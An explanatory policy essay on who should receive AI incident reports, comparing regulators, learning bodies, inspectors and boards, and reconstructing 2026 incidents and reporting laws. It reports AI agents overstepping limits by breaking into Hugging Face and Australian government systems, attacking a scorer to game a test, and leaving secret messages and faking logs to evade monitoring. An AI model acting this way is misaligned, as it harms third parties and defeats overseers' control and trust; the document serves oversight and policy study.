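# Who Should Receive AI Incident Reports: Shared Bodies, Independent Inspectors and Company Boards

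## Incident reports and who can receive them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit people have set for it. An incident report is an account of such an event, sent by someone who knows about it to a body with some responsibility for oversight. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and railways have filed similar reports for decades, and governments are now building reporting channels for AI.

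The need is greatest among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) inside their own test environments, and when an agent misbehaves there, the company holds the logs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of these actions reached an outside party, and people outside the company had little chance of noticing the rest. Each developer sees mainly its own incidents and ought to report them, so whoever designs a reporting channel has to decide who should receive the reports.

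### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as two different drugs stored in similar-looking bottles on the same shelf of a hospital ward. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a nurse picks the wrong bottle but the patient recognises the mistake and refuses the tablet. If the patient swallows the tablet and falls ill, that is an incident.

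The same three terms apply to AI systems. A model that can break into computer networks is a hazard, which its developer can discover by testing. In an example of a near miss from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a model makes a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. An incident need not injure anyone. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted applications through it. The department processed none of them, but the model had crossed a limit.

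Definitions of "incident" vary a good deal. IHI's *Patient Safety Definitions*, a healthcare glossary, counts a near miss, such as a refused tablet, as an incident. Wei and Heim also include near misses, while the main legal definitions are narrower. Distinguishing "incident" from "near miss" helps people designing reporting rules, who may well want one rule for harm and another for near misses.

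Wei and Heim add a stage between hazard and near miss called a situation, which is a hazard in an environment where it could do damage, such as a dangerous capability in a publicly released model. They group hazards and situations as "issues". Testers can find issues before anything has happened, unlike incidents, which become visible only once the system has acted on something.

Near misses are far more common than harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported events did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A channel that accepts only reports of harm would therefore lose most of the evidence, although the value of that evidence is less certain. Woodier, in a doctoral thesis on near misses in healthcare and other industries, found limited evidence that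 learning from them has improved safety. People often infer the benefit from the common cause hypothesis that near misses and accidents have the same causes. The hypothesis may hold for AI agents, but that is an assumption.

In October 2026 guidance, three US federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) defined an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it does not count as the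 primary cause of a control incident.

### Reporting, investigating, disclosing and sharing

People use "reporting" for several activities that need different rules. In Wei and Heim's terms, reporting goes one way, from a party that knows of an event to a body that oversees it. Disclosure also goes one way, but to the public or the people affected. Sharing goes in many directions among peers, often informally. Investigation is a separate activity, in which somebody examines the evidence and works out the causes.

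A developer can publish a blog post about an incident that no authority has formally received, or file a report that nobody investigates. For example, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, but the EU regime requires neither an independent external investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons across the industry.

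Mixing the activities up can also damage them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report. The Forum has some experience with sharing, since its member companies signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, but as an industry body it also has an interest in keeping mandatory duties narrow. The worry also has support outside the industry. Wei and Heim, who work at the research organisation RAND, list fear of liability among the reasons that people and companies in other industries most often give for staying silent.

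### The possible recipients

A regulator is a public body that can order changes or seek penalties. It receives the reports that the law requires developers to file, any other records it has the power to demand, and often complaints from users and third parties. In the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, regulators usually run the mandatory reporting channels for companies. Wei and Heim also note that a regulator may prefer not to invite reports that would make its own supervision look poor.

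A learning body collects reports from many organisations, looks for patterns and sends the lessons back. Its advantage is breadth, but it cannot punish and usually cannot compel anyone to report, so it relies on what reporters choose to send. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator. NASA has no power over airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

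An independent inspector is a person or body outside the developer's management that examines the evidence and establishes what happened and why. Of the possible recipients, an inspector can examine the most detailed evidence, including raw logs and the model itself, if a statute or contract grants access. An inspector invited by the developer sees only what the developer agrees to show. Inspectors generally cannot order a repair; the US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority. Aviation deliberately separates operators, regulators and investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

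The developer's board of directors, usually acting through a committee, is the only one of the four recipients inside the company. Directors can call for internal documents, question managers, halt a project and replace the chief executive without waiting for a legal process. But in practice they depend on what managers show them. They cannot see what happens inside other developers and have no authority over them.

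### Learning against accountability

Wei and Heim distinguish two goals for incident reporting systems, learning and accountability. A learning system tries to prevent future harm by getting people to adapt after past events. An accountability system holds someone responsible, through penalties or ordered corrections, and so deters carelessness. A single system could in theory do both, but Wei and Heim found such systems rare in practice because the two goals call for opposite designs.

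A little arithmetic shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer *R* in fines, lawsuits and reputation. If the developer stays silent, the event comes out anyway with probability *p*, and the developer then pays *R* plus an extra penalty *C* for hiding it. On cost alone, silence wins whenever

*p* × (*R* + *C*) < *R*.

If the penalty for hiding an incident (*C*) equals what the developer loses by reporting it (*R*), the developer gains by reporting only when the chance of discovery (*p*) is above 50%. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, *p* may be high. When it misbehaves in a test that only the developer logged, *p* may be 5%, and *C* then has to be more than nineteen times *R*. Sending the report to a body that cannot punish lowers *R*, which makes reporting more attractive. But it also removes *C* unless some other authority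 penalizes hiding, and without that penalty the developer has little reason beyond goodwill to report.

The sum leaves out the quality of the reports. A law can compel a company to file a form, but it is much harder to compel candour. A frank report, Hoefer notes, may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Engineers elsewhere need those details, but so do plaintiffs and prosecutors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes the result in cyber insurance, where companies and insurers turn to lawyers before safety engineers and bury forensic findings that might be evidence of negligence. Wei and Heim cite research that found some firms even keep fewer records on purpose. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports.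 That is a stated intention, so the real effect could be smaller.

The evidence for mandatory reporting is at least as concrete. When the US rail regulator copied aviation's voluntary system, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, account for an estimated 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration. A 2023 study by Kesari, discussed by Wei and Heim, found that requiring firms to notify state attorneys general of data breaches cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care once they knew they would have to disclose breaches. This evidence all comes from outside AI, but it suggests that neither goodwill nor legal duty will be enough on its own.

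Wei and Heim propose building several reporting channels with one goal each, as aviation does. GovAI would instead pilot a safe harbour within a mandatory regime. This rule would limit the penalties that can follow a prompt and honest report, or the legal use of that report.

### Seven design choices

The goal is the first of seven dimensions in Wei and Heim's framework, which they drew from nine US industries with established reporting systems.

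| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety (harm to people, property or environment); rights; security (outsiders exploit the system) |
| How far the risk materialised | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory by law |
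| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential (a few trusted parties know); anonymous |
| Actions after the report | Sharing with trusted parties; public disclosure; audit or investigation; regulatory action |

The choices are linked. A designer who wants learning will tend to choose a voluntary, confidential channel that accepts near misses and a recipient without regulatory power. If the aim is accountability, the designer will tend to favour a legal duty to report to a regulator, with companies named and a threshold close to actual harm. Many proposals leave some of these choices open. Of 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim coded, only three addressed all seven dimensions. Eighteen did not settle whether reporting would be mandatory, and thirteen did not specify who would submit the reports, who would receive them, or both.

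The framework's developers acknowledge that they picked industries where reporting is already well established and did not weigh its costs against its benefits. The framework sets out the choices but gives much less help in judging whether a given combination works.

### Five tests for a channel

A reporting channel can look complete on paper but receive very few reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most of the reporting provisions it examined name a recipient but leave the triggering event, the deadline, or both undefined. A checklist in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers whether a jurisdiction has an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses and arrangements for passing information on. Only its fifth item, published records of specific incidents since 2024, addresses whether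 reports are arriving. Five questions about the recipient test more directly whether a channel works.

1. Does the recipient hear of the event? Somebody has to notice it first, and developers miss things. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A recipient that listens only to developers shares their blind spots.

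2. Does it hear in time? The delay before detection and the delay before reporting add up. Anthropic took from July to late September 2026 to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, as Hoefer recounts, and a deadline that starts at detection would not have shortened that wait. Very short deadlines have their own cost. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they yield unreliable reports if they assume a finished analysis of causes, and Wei and Heim suggest a brief first notice that the company later amends.

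3. Does it understand what it hears? The recipient needs staff who can read an agent's logs, and it needs the developer to have kept them. Sometimes one company's logs will not be enough. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any explicit coordination.

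4. Does it have the power to act? That means power to stop a run or order a repair, and then to check that the repair happened. It also takes people and procedures, which a reporting mandate does not create by itself.

5. Does it pass the lesson to other developers? After OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. A board can do well on the first four questions and still fail here, because its competitors never learn what to look for.

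## How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Whether a recipient hears of an incident in time depends on four dates: when the AI system acted, when its developer found out, when someone told the people affected or a government, and when the public learned of it. A long delay before detection usually means nobody was watching the right logs. After detection, the developer decides how long to investigate before it tells anyone. Company reports, news coverage and government papers give enough dates for the main incidents of 2026 to roughly separate the delay before detection from the delay between detection and disclosure.

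### The victim that published first

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, noticed the year's best-known incident before the company responsible did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had detected an intrusion into its production systems earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out, though it did not know whose system it was.

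The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and they were taking a test of their hacking skills. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the core of the attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had exposed its own data. Two days later, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI that at first looked unrelated.

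The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had itself found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. A recipient that could read Hugging Face's evidence and recognise the server name might have warned OpenAI a few days earlier. The delay mattered because agents in other test runs were still taking control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July.

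OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the wait at roughly ten days from the attack, while the dates in OpenAI's technical report make it nine. Forlini reports that OpenAI staff have traced the activity leading up to the attack back to May, and counting from then, the wait was at least 50 days. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

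The first public account also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the agents' behaviour, concluded in August that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. A developer that relied on the July account might have guarded its answer keys and left its scoring system exposed. The early notice was still useful because it prompted at least one other developer to search its own records, but its recipients also needed the August findings.

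### A warning in a public inbox

OpenAI then searched its earlier training and test runs for other organisations that its models had affected. By mid-August, it had found activity on the websites of four Australian government bodies, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get round access controls, and they seem to have downloaded only public statistics. At Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, a model got into a statistics portal, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. The company later added a fifth body, the New South Wales parks service, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and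 its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Medicare case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (It was still 18 June in San Francisco when the agent broke in, so a count that starts from the American date and ends on the Australian one comes to 84.)

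OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. The subject was a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had identified, and OpenAI explained only further down that the model had also used it. Services Australia treated the message much like any other tip. Its staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, rated the incident as low impact and switched the portal off that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September.

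The email was also wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials. This mattered because an agency that believes nobody has taken its credentials has less reason to replace them. OpenAI had written that it found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September. In its later statement, which IT-Online reproduces, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

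*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September.

OpenAI had passed up an earlier opportunity to make the Medicare breach public. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that on 16 September the company published six other cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, along with a new process for disclosing such cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays Axios, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business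 days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases can take longer, particularly those that involve third parties. Publishing more slowly makes sense when a third party is involved, because the account might show attackers a hole that the victim has not yet closed. That does not justify delay in telling the victim, but the targets cover only publication.

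The Australian government was in no hurry to publish either. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. His staff were still checking logs, so he may have had practical reasons, but a public body that receives a report can delay publication as well as speed it up.

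### Developers searching their own records

Anthropic began a similar search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April.

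The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a fictional company's network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they attacked real companies. One model kept going after it recognised that its target was real.

Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. However, a public software registry's security systems caught part of one incident, removing a malicious package roughly an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it. By then 15 systems had run the package. Anthropic did not learn of the upload until its July review.

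SecurityWeek reports that that review missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR, by then the outside investigator of the three incidents. The batch included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The review had searched 141,006 runs, but it could cover only the records Anthropic knew to include, and the missing transcripts were found because an outsider had become involved.

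Two cases that came out in October involved no break-in. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day, without naming the systems affected. If the company had caught the application in May, it might have prevented the other 19.

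The false tip about an unsolved homicide reached the Philadelphia police on 18 July, during an automated test in which the model interacted with randomly selected websites. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ended the test and told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had caught the tip, so no investigator read it. It therefore did not mislead investigators, but the police also had no reason to ask where it had come from.

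On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the Institute had given the model internet access deliberately, so a faulty connection cannot account for what happened. This complicates Anthropic's judgement five days earlier that its own three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Both sets of tests ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards, so neither shows how the public version would behave.

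### Where the time went

Delays in the table run from the first day of the incident. Where a source gives only the month, the delay is a range. A dash marks a date missing from all of these accounts.

| Incident | First to find it | Occurred | Developer detected it | Notice | Published | Days to detection / then to notice / then to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 / 0 / 1 (OpenAI's account) |
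| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | OpenAI | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia | 23 September (Australian government) | 54 / 29 / 13 |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 27 July, to the organisations | 30 July | 85–114 / 3 / 3 |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Anthropic | January | August | — | — | 182–242 / — / — |
| Visa applications | — | May and August | — | 8 October, to the State Department | 9 October | 130–160 from the May filing to notice / then 1 |
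| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October, to the police | 9 October | 72 / 9 / 2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 in UK government tests | UK AI Security Institute | — | — | — | 4 August (the Institute) | — |

Four incidents have a complete set of dates, and in all four, most of the time between the incident and the developer's report passed before the developer knew about the incident. The margin is smallest in the Medicare case. TechRadar calls the wait between discovery and disclosure the most significant delay in that case, but one line of its article puts the discovery in July, whereas OpenAI gives mid-August. On OpenAI's dates, the breach went undetected for up to 54 days and then unreported for at least 29. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have ended them by sending a short message. Anthropic took three days to notify its three organisations,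 although it took nine to notify the Philadelphia police.

These figures probably understate the problem, because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. Most of the detection dates also come from the developers, and outsiders cannot easily check when an employee first saw a suspicious log. For Medicare, the Australian documents independently establish when the notice arrived, but the date OpenAI recorded the breach still comes from OpenAI.

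Outsiders often found an incident or made it public before the developer did. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and published five days before OpenAI did. The UK AI Security Institute reported what it had seen in its own tests. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, but the Australian government announced it. Journalists more often added details than broke the news of an incident. ABC News, for example, obtained the email to Services Australia, and the Wall Street Journal reported how long Hugging Face had waited for an answer.

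However, victims can't be relied on to raise the alarm. Hugging Face was unusual among the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are known to have broken into, because it detected the intrusion itself. It also runs a technology platform and has a security team that used AI tools to reconstruct the attack. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email.

That one detection led to much of what came to light later in the summer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched for other affected organisations, which led to the Australian cases. Anthropic's review also followed the incident, and the fourth Anthropic break-in came to light because METR was investigating the first three. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might have led to the same discoveries without Hugging Face, since it led investigators to the stolen credentials within a day. But that alert came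 six days after the attack had ended, and it concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems. If the agents had done nothing there to trigger it, Hugging Face's announcement would have been the only lead.

### One contractor behind three incidents

Anthropic's three July incidents all happened in, or through, a test environment run by Irregular, one of the outside firms that Anthropic uses for cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew the connection was open until the July review. This one fault led to break-ins at three organisations by three different models. Each victim could have seen only what happened on its own systems, with nothing to link it to the other break-ins.

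Google and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing. An evaluation firm may sell similar environments to several companies, so a mistake in one could easily be present in the others. Anthropic did not say in its report whether any other developer's models had used the faulty environment, but it urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. If the other clients of Irregular, the contractor, had the same open connection, none of them could have seen the pattern alone, and Irregular would have been best placed to spot it.

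A contractor may have reasons to keep quiet, however. Its contracts may forbid it to tell one client about another's incident, and it could lose business if it was at fault. In this case Irregular worked with Anthropic on the review and opened its own investigation, but only after Anthropic had found suspicious transcripts. A reporting rule that binds only developers would leave each developer to discover the fault separately. A recipient could help by asking that every report name the outside firm that built or ran the test environment, and then contacting that firm's other clients.

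Not every incident in 2026 involved Irregular. The Hugging Face attack began in an environment that OpenAI ran itself, and the UK AI Security Institute was conducting its own test. The Hugging Face case did involve a different kind of shared supplier, the software company JFrog. OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in a JFrog product, and any other customer running the same version could have had the same weakness. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it test the fixes. Software companies have long-established routines for this, in which the finder tells the maker and the maker sends a fix to every customer.

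Developers also share tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its records from two public benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, especially closely because it understood that the attack had happened during a CyberGym evaluation. OpenAI's technical report identifies the test as ExploitGym, although some CyberGym components were involved. The mix-up seems to have done no harm, since Anthropic was searching its other evaluations anyway. But a company with less time might have checked only the benchmark it had heard about, so a report meant to help other developers should identify the exact test, its version and the firm that supplied it.

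## Deciding what must be reported and how fast

A reporting law covers only events that meet its definition of a reportable incident. The recipient learns of other events only if someone reports them voluntarily. In the summer of 2026, California was the only US state with a frontier AI reporting law in force, and its officials judged that the Hugging Face attack did not meet that law's definition.

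The table compares that law with other enacted laws and one federal bill. The Illinois row has two dashes because the summary of the law by The Paypers, a payments news site, gives no deadline and no rule on near misses.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident, which in most categories requires death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Excluded, except for some deception of the developer |
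| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The 2025 bill covered potential harm; the final act is closer to California's |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | — | — |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force since August 2025 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No separate duty; the Code asks for data on related near misses |
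| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems whose duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Excluded |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the US House | Attempts to escape control, theft of model weights, dangerous capabilities and others | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent danger | Included if luck, not the developer's safeguards, prevented the harm |

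### The state laws

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. Under the statute, a critical safety incident is any of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
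2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. "Catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

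Earlier drafts of California's law were broader. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". As a result, companies now have to report hacking only if it causes physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. New York's bill at that time required a report even when there was only a potential for serious harm. But New York redrafted its law along Californian lines before it took effect, so that broader requirement may not have survived.

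### Two reporting duties in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, including frontier developers' leading models. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

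Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI component in a medical device. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses, because they don't lead to any of these outcomes. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those duties start, few companies will have anything to report under Article 73.

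A frontier developer whose unreleased agent breaks into another company therefore has to look at Article 55 and the Code, while a supplier whose hiring software unlawfully discriminates against applicants will have to look at Article 73. If diagnostic software injures a patient, its maker reports under the medical device rules instead, because for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

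### The proposed federal law

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, about two weeks before the core of the Hugging Face attack. Its trigger is much wider than California's. A developer would have to report:

- behaviour in which a model attempts to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access;
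- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations at a dangerous scale;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this has serious implications for security;
- capabilities that could help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise build;
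- near misses of any of these kinds;
- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation.

The capability items are hazards rather than incidents. A developer could owe a report on them before its model has done anything wrong.

The near-miss clause applies when serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented only by something other than the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's action or luck. It does not apply if an agent tries to reach the internet and the developer's firewall stops it, but it can apply if the firewall fails and the target happens to be offline. This distinction is sensible because, once the firewall has failed, another attempt may succeed.

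Two other bills in Congress would set 72-hour reporting deadlines. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte proposed in July. The act has four reporting triggers, three of which require no harm. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents.

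### The federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published guidance for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. Its central term is "control incident", which means significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the actions need not cause injury or financial loss. Unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery can all qualify. A "control near miss" is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This definition is broader than the House bill's near-miss clause because it can include cases in which the developer's own safeguards worked.

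An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Deleting a customer's files can therefore be a control incident if the agent acted on its own initiative, but not if it followed hidden instructions on a web page. The distinction helps engineers decide whether to fix the model's behaviour or its defences against attackers. It is awkward as a reporting trigger, because the company may need days of log analysis to find out whether an attacker directed the action. TechRadar's contributor also objects that the definition leaves out some attacks that businesses using agents have to worry about.

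The National Law Review summary groups the ten practices by stage:

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, a strict list of permitted network connections, a way to stop agents quickly |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Drills, severity scores, outside auditors, a risk assessment before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, its software, the host machine and the network |
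| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Attacking the monitors to test them, and keeping agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keeping weights, environments, time-stamped logs and rejected actions |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected agents, pausing similar ones, revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
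| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notifying them and sharing timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then volunteering details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishing details where appropriate |

All ten are voluntary, and the agencies state that the document is not legal or compliance advice. The lawyers writing in National Law Review nevertheless expect it to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, with the new definitions appearing in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Their prediction is plausible, since few other official documents describe what a careful developer does when an agent escapes containment.

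According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

### The Hugging Face attack under each trigger

OpenAI's agents left a closed test of their hacking skills, took control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and broke into Hugging Face. The definitions lead to quite different answers when applied to these facts.

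California's categories for access to weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody died or was physically injured, even though OpenAI clearly did lose control of its agents. The catastrophic harm category doesn't apply either, because no public account puts the damage anywhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Deception is the closest fit. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an effort to defeat monitoring. The test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. The deception must also have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the statute gives no way to measure. I think an agent swarm that falsifies logs while attacking another company is at least arguably evidence of such a risk.

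 California officials concluded otherwise: as GovAI recounts, they said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

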